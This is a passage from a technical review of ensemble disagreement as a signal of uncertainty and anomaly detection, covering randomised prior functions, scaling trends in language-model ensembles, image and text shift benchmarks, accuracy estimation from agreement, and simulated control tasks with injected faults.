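Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained on a single example with input $(1,0)$ and value 3. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 3. Because $x_2=0$ in this example, $w_2$ keeps its random starting value. On a new input $(1,2)$, each member predicts $3+2w_2$. If the starting weights have variance $\alpha^2$, the variance of the predictions is $4\alpha^2$.

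In general, the variance across members on an input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of the input that points in directions no training example covers. In a test with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula had a median error of 1.9 per cent.

If the true weights came from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, the correct uncertainty would be $\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$. The ensemble's estimate is therefore off by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be very large or very small. Nothing in training pushes $\alpha$ towards $\tau$.

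Young concludes that disagreement tracks the optimisation instead of the uncertainty. That is right about the value itself, but the problem matters less for anomaly detection. The factor $\alpha^2$ multiplies the variance on every input equally, so it changes neither the ranking of inputs nor the AUROC. A threshold set on normal data from the same ensemble also adjusts for the factor. In this linear model the spread is a decent novelty detector, because it is zero on inputs that combine directions seen in training and grows with the part of the input outside those directions. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would do more damage than a badly chosen $\alpha$, because it would pull $w_2$ to zero in every member and erase the spread.

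In more realistic models, the ranking can be wrong as well as the scale. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied models with a random, fixed first layer and a trained last layer. They proved that when such models have more features than training examples, the average of infinitely many members equals one infinitely wide model. The variance across members is therefore the expected squared gap between a member and that wide model. It measures how much the prediction would change with added capacity, rather than how little data there is nearby. This variance is proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty if the random features behave like Gaussian variables. With ReLU features, the common choice in neural networks, the variance and the Bayesian measure differed substantially in an example with six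 data points.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a partial defence. They retrained classifiers on randomly reweighted versions of the data, each with several seeds, and separated the disagreement due to the data from that due to the seeds. Most of it came from the seeds, and an ordinary ensemble captures that part. They also proved that the combined measure approaches the true epistemic uncertainty as the data grow. The proof assumes that the data determine the parameters, which is false for the hidden coin, and that the model family contains the truth, which is usually false when all members share a bias. *Position* (2025) gives an example of such a bias, in which the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is low and the error is counted as chance noise.

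### Randomised priors

The standard reply to Young's second theorem is that a builder can choose the leftover noise. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) pairs each ensemble member with a second network whose random weights never change, and calls that network's output a prior function. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs. Training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the data, which cancels the prior function wherever there are examples. Far from the examples, training doesn't force this cancellation, so the members' predictions still differ.

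Prior functions were designed for critics. If an agent has not yet collected any reward, every critic in its ensemble may predict zero for every state, including rooms the agent has never entered. The critics then agree about those rooms for no good reason. With prior functions, some critics will probably give an unvisited room a positive value and others a negative one.

For linear models, the method is exact. Suppose the observed values contain Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the true weights come from a normal distribution with variance $\lambda$. For each member, the builder draws prior weights $\tilde\theta$ from that distribution, adds fresh noise of the same variance to every training value $y_i$ to get $\tilde y_i$, and finds the $\theta$ that minimises

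$$\sum_i\bigl(\tilde y_i-f_{\tilde\theta}(x_i)-f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The sum $f_{\tilde\theta}+f_\theta$ is then a random draw from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over models given the data. The penalty here applies only to the trainable part. In the two-weight example, it would hold the trainable $w_2$ at zero but leave the prior's $w_2$ unchanged, so the variance on the new input would be $4\lambda$, the correct value.

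The result holds only if the model is linear in its weights, the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, the penalty matches the ratio of noise to prior variance, and training reaches the minimum. The prior must also describe what the builder believes before seeing the data. Osband and colleagues present the result as a sanity check on simple cases, not as a guarantee for deep networks.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) extended the exact result to infinitely wide networks, which behave like linear models during training under a particular scaling of the weights. Even in that limit, an ordinary ensemble trained with squared error does not produce posterior samples, because the random starting function has too little variance. Adding a suitable random, untrainable function to each member supplies the missing variance. At ordinary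 widths, the modified ensembles did better than standard ones in various out-of-distribution tests.

Most of the evidence for prior functions in reinforcement learning concerns exploration. Osband and colleagues used a chain of up to 60 steps in which only one sequence of moves earns the reward, and only the ensemble with prior functions coped with the longer chains. It was also the only method tested that earned any positive reward in a task that required swinging a pole upright. An ensemble does well on such tasks by disagreeing about unfamiliar states, so the results are encouraging for using disagreement as an alarm, but they don't measure the false-alarm rate. Sedlmeier and colleagues' detection results with fixed random networks are more direct evidence.

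In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues found that prior functions significantly improved joint predictions for several inputs, and that resampling the data helped further when the noise varied from input to input. But the trainable network has to be large enough for the ensemble's variance to reflect its errors. In *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020), ensembles of large networks with prior functions had high variance outside the training data. Smaller networks could not fit the target everywhere, and their variance did not reliably reflect the resulting errors, even on familiar inputs.

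Prior functions would probably not make the critics disagree in the wet aisle either, because all five would already have learned to cancel their prior functions on images of shiny floors.

### Larger networks often disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, documented a collapse in disagreement as ensemble members get larger. Kirsch started with a case where the cause is clear, grouping 24 image classifiers into 12 pairs, then 8 triples, and so on up to two groups of 12, and treating each group's average prediction as a single member. Larger groups have more similar averages, so the disagreement between groups shrinks towards zero. The rest of the disagreement remains inside the groups, so it can't be detected by comparing their averages.

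The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers. As the groups grew, the AUROC for telling the two kinds of image apart slowly fell. Some of that fall may come from having fewer groups to compare, since two groups give a much noisier estimate of spread than 24 do.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does similar averaging internally, because each layer combines the outputs of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In tests with ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits, ensembles of wider networks had lower mutual information on both digits and unfamiliar images, while their accuracy barely changed. Kirsch then extracted ten different subnetworks from a single wide network, and their disagreement nearly matched that of ten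 separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis, but Kirsch notes that other explanations are possible.

The most useful result for an alarm is that the AUROC for separating digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly with width. Disagreement scores fell for both kinds of image, but their relative order was preserved. However, Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became significantly worse with networks trained on CIFAR-10.

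Members can also agree too much at ordinary model sizes. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that, for several standard graph architectures, separately trained members made very similar predictions, even under a distribution shift that increased their errors.

Increasing model size does not always reduce the spread. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) varied model size and compared random variants of one network instead of separately trained members. The spread fell with size in vision transformers, but in residual networks it stayed roughly flat or rose, depending on how they generated the variants. The amount of training data had a more regular effect. In most of their image experiments, including some with ordinary ensembles of five and ten members, average epistemic uncertainty fell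 as a power of the number of training examples. A detector's old threshold is therefore likely to be too high after retraining on a larger dataset.

### Spread in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) report the most extensive measurements in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. Within each of three open model families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, they compared models that differed only in their random seeds. DataDecide has separate versions trained on two text collections, C4 and Dolma. They also paired models of similar size from two generations of the Qwen family and trained a series of small models that predict text one character at a time. They tested the public models on web text from August 2026 to limit the chance that the models had trained on it.

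At each position, every member assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The method forms a pooled prediction by averaging the members' log probabilities, then rescaling so that the pooled probabilities sum to one. The spread is the average log loss of the members minus the log loss of the pool. Because the spread equals the average divergence between the pool and its members, the program can calculate it without knowing which token comes next.

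The pool's loss is still higher than a perfect predictor's. This excess corresponds to the shared error, which includes whatever no model of that size and design can represent. As in the ambiguity decomposition, a typical member's avoidable loss is the spread plus the shared error.

Both parts fell approximately as powers of the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{spread}\propto N^{-\gamma},\qquad \text{shared error}\propto N^{-a}.$$

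| Family | Spread exponent $\gamma$ | Shared-error exponent $a$ | Spread left after tenfold growth | Shared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 69% | 58% |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen pairs | 0.118 | 0.276 | 76% | 53% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 63% | 47% |
| Character models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 83% | 68% |

For Pythia, the paper gives two spread exponents, 0.138 and 0.200, both smaller than the shared-error exponent of 0.285.

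These results may seem to contradict Kirsch's, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles reveal a growing share of the uncertainty as models get bigger. But the two findings measure different things. Suppose a small model's avoidable loss is 100 units, of which 20 are spread and 80 are shared error. With the exponents for DataDecide on Dolma, a model 100 times larger has about 10 units of spread and 25 of shared error. The disagreement has halved, yet its share of the avoidable loss has risen from 20 to 29 per cent. (The starting split is invented.)

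The growing share is less certain than the shrinking spread. Calculating the shared error requires the loss of a perfect predictor, which nobody knows, and for some plausible values the share grows only slowly. As a check, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a reference model in place of the perfect predictor and again found that the share rose overall in every family. However, the references for the Qwen and Delphi models were larger models from the same families, and any mistakes a reference has in common with the members are missed, as they are with a biased anchor.

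### Members that share part of their training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so builders often train one model part of the way, copy it, and let each copy continue on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this costs in their character models. If the copies separate after a fraction $b/T$ of the training, the share of spread lost, relative to fully independent members, is about

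$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

When copies of a model share the first eighth of training and then train separately, their estimates have about a third less spread than those of independent models. The reduction is 63 per cent if they separate halfway through and about 82 per cent if they separate with a tenth of training left. If each copy is as accurate as an independent model, the lost spread has become error that the copies share.

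LoRA saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small add-on matrices. Pairs of LoRA models that started from a late checkpoint had a quarter to half the spread of copies that updated all their weights. Combining this result with the formula gives the LoRA pairs roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the spread of independent models. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network similarly share their history, which matters when a system optimises against them.

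Penalizing agreement during training increased the spread between ensemble members at every model size, but it also made the individual members worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble.

### What the trends mean for a threshold

An alarm threshold is an absolute number, so it can become too high when the spread shrinks. Suppose an ensemble's spread is below 10 on 95 per cent of normal inputs and about 14 on a certain kind of anomaly. If models 100 times larger replace the members and every spread halves, the anomalies now have a spread of about 7, and the old threshold of 10 misses them all. It also produces almost no false alarms, so an operator who counts only those would think the detector had improved. A new threshold of 5, set on fresh normal data, restores the original performance.

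That remedy works only if spread shrinks at the same rate on normal and anomalous inputs, and the language-model data suggest that it may not. Spread was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text, which helps detection, but it could also fall at a different rate as models grow. Spread also fell more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict. The highest scores on normal text probably come largely from such tokens, so a builder who lowered the threshold in line with the average would set it too low and get more false alarms. It is safer to measure the new distribution of scores than to extrapolate from the old one. The calibration text should also resemble the text in use, including in context length, because spread is much higher when the models have only a few tokens of context.

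Late branching also requires a new threshold, but the formula does not show whether the copies lose spread evenly across inputs. If they do, resetting the threshold is enough, but if they lose most of it on inputs where their shared early training left them with the same error, no threshold will make those errors detectable again.

As the visible share of error grows, disagreement understates a typical member's average error by a smaller factor, but the threshold is not directly affected. In the invented example, the avoidable loss was five times the spread for the small model and about 3.5 times for the large one, so most of the error was still shared.

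None of these averages shows whether an ensemble detects individual anomalies. Suppose one passage in a thousand is anomalous and has ten times the ordinary spread. Those passages contribute about 1 per cent of the average. If the members of a larger ensemble agreed completely on all of them, the detector would miss every one, but the average would fall by only 1 per cent, too little to notice beside the 24 to 37 per cent drop that tenfold growth brings in the public models. In one test, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did look at individual contexts, ranking them by estimated error. Among the larger public models, spread predicted that ranking better than the entropy of a single model did. But the error estimates came from the same reference models, so the test could not count errors that a reference shared with the members.

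## Benchmark tests on shifted images and text

Trends averaged over many inputs do not show how well an ensemble of ordinary size flags individual unusual inputs. Most experiments on that question use classifiers, which assign a probability to each label in a fixed set, such as cat, dog and truck. Researchers train an ensemble on one dataset, then test it on inputs that are corrupted, collected differently, or from a class outside the label set.

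The results apply only partly to critics and reward models. A classifier's probabilities express some uncertainty, but a plain critic outputs a single number, so uncertainty shows only in the spread between critics. A classifier also can't correctly label an image from a class it wasn't trained on, whereas a critic can correctly estimate the value of a state that wasn't in its training data, because every state has a true value.

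### Early results

Besides the letters described earlier, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their ensembles on other unknown classes. They tested networks trained on photographs of house numbers with images of animals and vehicles, and networks trained on ImageNet's dogs with its remaining categories. The ensemble's averaged prediction became less certain on the unknown classes as they added members. They also compared the digit and house-number ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units. Dropout gave some confident predictions on the unknown classes.

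Their small regression test is closer to the case of value estimates. They trained five networks to minimise squared error, as many critics are trained, on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, and used the spread of the networks' predictions to measure uncertainty. This method did worse than an ensemble whose members also learned to predict a variance for each input.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In a database of online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error across the corrupted datasets, in percentage points.

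| Data | Single network, median | Ensemble of ten, median | Single network, upper quartile | Ensemble of ten, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7 | 3.7 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | 10.2 | 3.2 | 16.4 | 5.3 |
| Advertisements | 9.7 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 14.1 |

The ensembles did far better on images but not on advertisements, though they still predicted clicks more accurately under most levels of shift. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ones.

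For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on 10 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts. They used posts on the other 10 topics as shifted data and sentences from an unrelated collection as entirely unfamiliar data. Of the methods they compared, only ensembles were consistently less certain on the shifted posts. The hardest test used DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria. Ensembles again did best, but their predictions with at least 90 per cent confidence were right less than 65 per cent of the time.

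These studies mostly scored the uncertainty of the ensemble's averaged prediction, which combines disagreement between members with each member's own uncertainty. They therefore show that ensembles are useful on shifted data, but not that disagreement is the reason.

### Comparison with a single larger model

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two parts. If a network gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, they define its uncertainty as $U(p)=1-\sum_c p_c^2$, which is zero when the network is certain. For an ensemble whose averaged prediction is $\bar p$,

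$$U(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_m)+\text{variance between members}.$$

The variance plays the same part here as mutual information does when entropy measures the uncertainty.

If disagreement carried its own information about a shift, it should be higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones even when the ensemble members' average uncertainty is the same. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted images were corrupted or newly collected images of the same classes. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images overall, but among images with equal average uncertainty, the difference was only a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both.

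They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network that was equally accurate. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on newly collected ones, about what they would expect from two matched ensembles. Disagreement therefore seems largely to measure how much a bigger network would help on a given image, which fits the proof by Dern and colleagues for a simpler kind of model.

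Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the width of their networks improved neither calibration nor accuracy under medium or strong corruption. This seems to conflict with the findings of Abe and colleagues, who, however, chose larger networks that matched the ensemble's performance. Abe and colleagues concede that such networks are not always easy to train, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve results.

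Recent work has not overturned either finding. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared a single network, dropout, an ordinary ensemble, and BatchEnsemble, a cheaper design whose members share most of their weights. The ordinary ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration and was best at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, while BatchEnsemble behaved more like a single network. All four used the same architecture, so the study did not test a larger single model. Under the strongest corruptions, the ordinary ensemble's accuracy fell from 95.2 to 57.5 per cent, and its calibration error rose from under 1 percentage point to about 21.

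The result of Abe and colleagues concerns what disagreement adds to the members' own uncertainty. A plain critic expresses no uncertainty, so the result does not make disagreement redundant for it. A critic that predicts a range of possible rewards might detect as much on its own as an ensemble does, and could be used as a baseline for a proposed ensemble of critics. Abe and colleagues also used only shifts that preserved the classes, so they did not test inputs from unknown classes.

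Tests on numerical predictions are still necessary. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) studies networks that replace slow engineering simulations and predict whole fields of numbers. It notes that only testing can show whether an ensemble's members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

### The wrong-question argument

Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about labels is not the same as novelty, and their objection applies to this whole line of work. They found that the usual scores separated ImageNet photographs containing several objects from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which match no ImageNet label, as about ordinary test images. Across 14 models, scores based on the classifiers' outputs missed over 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold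 was set to pass 95 per cent of familiar ones.

The deeper problem is that a network's features may lack the information needed to detect an unfamiliar input. When Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, its internal features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs, barely above chance. Training did not favour features that separate dogs from cats, because they would not have helped with the task. Several networks trained on those three classes could all lack such features.

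In the text experiment, a language model classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It gave high-confidence answers on nearly all inputs from two other datasets, so uncertainty scores missed more than 95 per cent of the inputs from SNLI and 92 per cent of those from the second dataset. The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, and missing the shift did no harm where the model's confident answers were correct.

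Most of the experiments also concern single classifiers. To test epistemic uncertainty, Li and colleagues fixed a network's features and applied an approximate Bayesian method to its last layer. Detection worsened as the training data grew, until it was no better than with a single model. This supports their argument that unlimited data would remove the disagreement. But separately trained networks have many more weights that the data may not determine, so the experiment does not show how fast disagreement between them would disappear.

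Some poor detection scores come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper distinguishes this flaw from the limitation that Li and colleagues describe, which would remain on a benchmark without this flaw.

The best reply is that disagreement estimates how much of a model's error is avoidable, even though it does not measure novelty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) starts from regret, the amount by which a model's expected error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. For a Bayesian model, the variance of its predictions is exactly its expected regret under squared error, and mutual information is its expected regret under log loss.

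A perfect regret score and a perfect novelty score would flag different inputs. Paplhám and colleagues illustrate this with a curve that oscillates quickly in one region and has little training data in another. The regret score flags the first region, where the model fits the curve badly despite having data, while the novelty score flags the second, even if the model fits well there.

They then ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well each identified regret and by how well each detected unfamiliar images. For a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 human labels per image, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only fourteen methods, and they rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 under two other measures of loss. But they were also low on most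 of the other classification datasets, so a good AUROC on unknown classes is weak evidence that a method will find bad estimates. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, when the task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph. This task most resembles value estimation because the answer is a number.

This reply works for critics and reward models, because an operator mostly needs to know whether an estimate is wrong, not whether the walls have a new color. It does not help with the wet aisle, where the regret was very large but the disagreement was small. Variance equals expected regret only for a Bayesian model whose assumptions hold. Paplhám and colleagues cite synthetic tests in which methods of this kind captured none of the trained models' bias.

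### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Disagreement can also be used to estimate a model's error rate on a whole dataset without labels. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random seeds and counted how often the two classified new images differently. If each network is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of images, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to $2\epsilon$, if they never err on the same image. In practice it was close to $\epsilon$. For pairs that differed only in starting weights or data order, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

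They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is well calibrated. Let $h_k(x)$ be the share of all possible seeds whose networks give input $x$ the label $k$. The condition is that when a share $q$ of networks choose a label, that label is right a fraction $q$ of the time. A randomly chosen network picks label $k$ with probability $h_k$, and the label is then right with probability $h_k$, so

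$$\text{expected accuracy}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k h_k(x)\,h_k(x)\Bigr]=\text{expected agreement}.$$

The last step holds because two random networks both choose label $k$ with probability $h_k^2$.

Suppose that 70 per cent of networks label every image in a group as a cat and 30 per cent label it as a dog. Two random networks disagree on 42 per cent of these images. If 70 per cent of the images show cats and the rest show dogs, a random network is also wrong on 42 per cent of them. If a shift brings in images that get the same votes but all show dogs, the error rate on them rises to 70 per cent while disagreement stays at 42 per cent.

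Jiang and colleagues tested the method on shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. With pretrained networks, disagreement approximately matched error for nine of the twelve shifts. The exceptions were the shifts from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and found that an ensemble's calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which makes the estimate least reliable at high disagreement, when users most need it. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

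*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to predict accuracy that does not require disagreement to equal error. When researchers plot many networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on the original data, the points often fall on a straight line. When they do, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also tend to fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A user can find the agreement line without labels and use it to predict accuracy. Suppose pairs that agree on 90 per cent of the original data agree on 70 per cent of the shifted data, and pairs that agree on 80 per cent of the original agree on 50 per cent of the shifted. A network with 85 per cent accuracy on the original data should then have about 60 per cent on the shifted data. The user can check whether the agreement rates form a line before trusting the prediction. The paper reports the pattern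 across many networks and datasets but does not claim it is universal.

Agreement may also show which of several models or datasets is worse, even when poor calibration makes its estimated error rate wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy under shift, used artistic renderings of ImageNet classes and microscope images of cells. Calibration was poor on both and much worse on the cells, but the rank correlation between agreement and performance was 0.926 on the renderings and 0.979 on the cells.

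These methods are most useful as an alarm when applied to batches of inputs. If the disagreement rate rises over a day's data, that is a reasonable warning that accuracy has fallen, though it does not show which inputs the models got wrong. A stable rate does not rule out a rise in errors on which all the models agree.

The calibration condition has a counterpart for value estimates. If the true value behaves like one more critic's estimate, the average squared gap between a critic and the true value equals the average squared gap between two critics. In the wet aisle, the average squared gap is 5 between two critics but 5,627 between a critic and the reward the robot collected.

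### Training members to disagree

Ordinary training doesn't control how much ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Some methods instead train members to agree on known data and disagree elsewhere. D-BAT trains each new classifier to fit the labelled data while giving different answers from earlier classifiers on unlabelled, unfamiliar inputs. DivDis trains several heads on one network to fit the labelled data while making their predictions on the unlabelled inputs as independent as possible.

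This could help with errors that different random seeds don't remove. Suppose all five warehouse critics treat a shiny floor as a clean one. A sixth critic that must fit the same training runs but disagree with the others on pictures of puddles has to use another cue, such as the floor's colour or texture. The critics would then disagree in the wet aisle. However, the builder needs pictures of puddles, or something similar enough, before the robot meets one.

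Detectron uses forced disagreement to test a whole batch for shift. It trains new classifiers to match an existing one on the training data and disagree with it on the batch, then repeats the process with a batch of normal data. If the new batch resembles the training data, matching the original classifier on the training data largely prevents the new classifiers from disagreeing with it on the batch. If they disagree with it much more often on the new batch than on the normal one, the new batch has probably shifted in a way that matters for the task.

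*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* applies the idea to critics. It builds on an earlier loss function for ordinary regression called DENN. Let $X$ be the normal data, $X'$ a set of "repulsive" inputs near the edge of the normal data, and $g$ a reference model trained beforehand. Each member $f_i$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X}\bigl(f_i(x)-y\bigr)^2+\frac{\lambda}{|X'|}\sum_{x\in X'}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(f_i(x)-g(x))^2}{2\delta^2}\right).$$

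The first term rewards accuracy on normal data. The second is largest when a member matches the reference model on repulsive inputs, so training pushes their outputs apart on those inputs. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this push, and $\delta$ sets its range.

The critic version needs no reference model. A critic normally learns by moving its value for a state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus its own discounted value for the next state. The critics still learn this way on normal data, but on repulsive data the second loss term pushes each critic away from its own target. The repulsive data come from simulations with altered physics, such as a heavier robot.

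This objective does not directly require the critics to differ from one another. They could satisfy it and still agree if they all moved away from similar targets in the same direction. The penalty also matters only when the gap is small. With $\delta$ set to 0.01, as in the experiments, it falls to about 1 per cent of its maximum once the gap reaches 0.03. Any large spread must therefore come from the way errors grow during training, which experiments have to confirm.

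In experiments on a simulated four-legged robot with varying mass, the variance among the critics' estimates separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions through three stages of training, as the range of familiar masses grew. A rival method that also diversifies its critics separated the conditions well after the first round of further training but rarely after the second.

The experimenters also used the variance to decide when a controller was ready for a real four-legged robot, the ANYmal-D. They recorded ten runs of the robot under a safe controller and scored them with the critics. After they trained a new controller with added masses of up to 1 kg, the variance was above the threshold, so they did not deploy the controller. They widened the range to 3 kg and trained further, which brought the variance below the threshold. In 60-second trials, the robot then carried a 3 kg load across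 three kinds of floor without failure. The trials support the decision to approve the second controller, but they do not show that the first would have failed.

All these methods depend on a sample of unfamiliar data, and the critic method needs two samples. It uses repulsive simulations to make the critics disagree and recordings from the intended setting to decide when to stop training. The simulations varied only one physical property at a time, so critics that learned to disagree about heavier loads might still wrongly agree about a failing sensor.

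Li and colleagues measured a similar dependence in classifiers. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third label for "anything else" that was taught using cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly gave the third label to bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to give it to hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a network to be unsure about a broad set of images outside its known classes. Detection improved on most test sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Accuracy on shifted images of known classes fell by more than 10 per cent, because the training also made the network less sure about images it could otherwise have classified.

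## Simulated control tasks with injected sensor and dynamics faults

An agent that controls a machine partly determines its own inputs, because each action changes the next state, whereas in the classifier benchmarks a network's answer to one image doesn't affect the next image. A broken motor may seem harmless until it has driven the machine into an unusual state, and some faults never produce an unusual reading. To study such cases, experimenters train an agent in a simulator, introduce a known fault at a known step, and compare the detectors' scores with and without the fault.

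Some of these experiments measure the spread among critics' value estimates, like the work on the four-legged robot whose critics learned to disagree, while others compare policies (networks that choose the action) or transition models. The choice affects which changes a detector should respond to. A heavier load changes how a robot moves, so its transition models ought to disagree, but if the robot still earns the same reward, its critics' estimates remain correct.

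### Critics against dropout

The earliest experiments used critics and changed the task instead of injecting faults. In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues trained an agent to cross a 12-by-4 grid from a start in the left half, through an opening in a wall, to a goal in the right half. They then swapped the two sides, so that the agent and goal were in positions that had never occurred in training. They compared the ten-headed critic described earlier with critics that used dropout.

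The ten heads disagreed more in the swapped grid than in the original one throughout 10,000 training episodes, and their disagreement in the original grid shrank as training went on. Dropout's uncertainty was sometimes higher in the swapped grid, especially early in training, but was later higher in the original grid, so whether a dropout alarm worked would have depended on when training stopped.

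In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) added a threshold that flags a state when its uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above the average on the training data. If the scores were normally distributed, this would flag about 16 per cent of familiar states, which is a lot for an operator to check. They tested the threshold on the grid by moving the start and goal areas one column further at a time, and on LunarLander by moving the landing pad in stages from the upper left to the lower right.

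The measure of success was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of shifted states that trigger an alarm. The critic heads scored from 0.674 for the smallest shift to 0.958 for a shift of five columns in the grid, and reached 0.903 on LunarLander. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the grid and between 0.280 and 0.484 on LunarLander, with no clear relation to the size of the shift.

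The score of 0.674 is poor, because a detector that flagged every state would score 0.667 if familiar and shifted states were equally common. But the smallest shift, of one column, was an unfair test. 64 per cent of the possible combinations of start and goal columns after that shift could also have occurred in training, yet the test counted every combination as unfamiliar.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of two simple control tasks and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, they compared critics. In Pendulum, they compared the actions the networks chose, so those results concern policies. They ran each test five times.

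| Task and change | Models compared | Ensemble's mean AUROC | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole four times as long | Critics | 0.883 | 0.993 |
| CartPole, gravity ten times as strong | Critics | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Pendulum, pole a tenth as long | Policies | about 0.60 | 0.619 |
| Pendulum, pole a twentieth of the mass | Policies | 0.573 | 0.596 |

The score of 0.993 was an outlier, since the other four trials with the long pole scored between 0.826 and 0.870. On average, the ensemble matched DropConnect's score of 0.880 with the long pole, but its results varied less between trials. DropConnect is a relative of dropout that randomly removes weights instead of units. Critics did much better than policies, but the tasks and training algorithms also differed, so the comparison does not show that critics are better detectors in general.

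In Pong, more severe corruption did not always make anomalies easier to detect. As severity increased, the critic ensemble's best AUROC rose from 0.647 to 0.831 for random noise, but fell from 0.910 to 0.841 for motion blur and from 0.823 to 0.634 for coarser pixels. Heavy blurring may have made detection harder by removing the ball from the image, so that the critics' value estimates differed less.

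Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested the detectors only on altered versions in which the trained agent failed. Every correct alarm was therefore useful, but the tests did not measure how often the critics would disagree about a harmless change.

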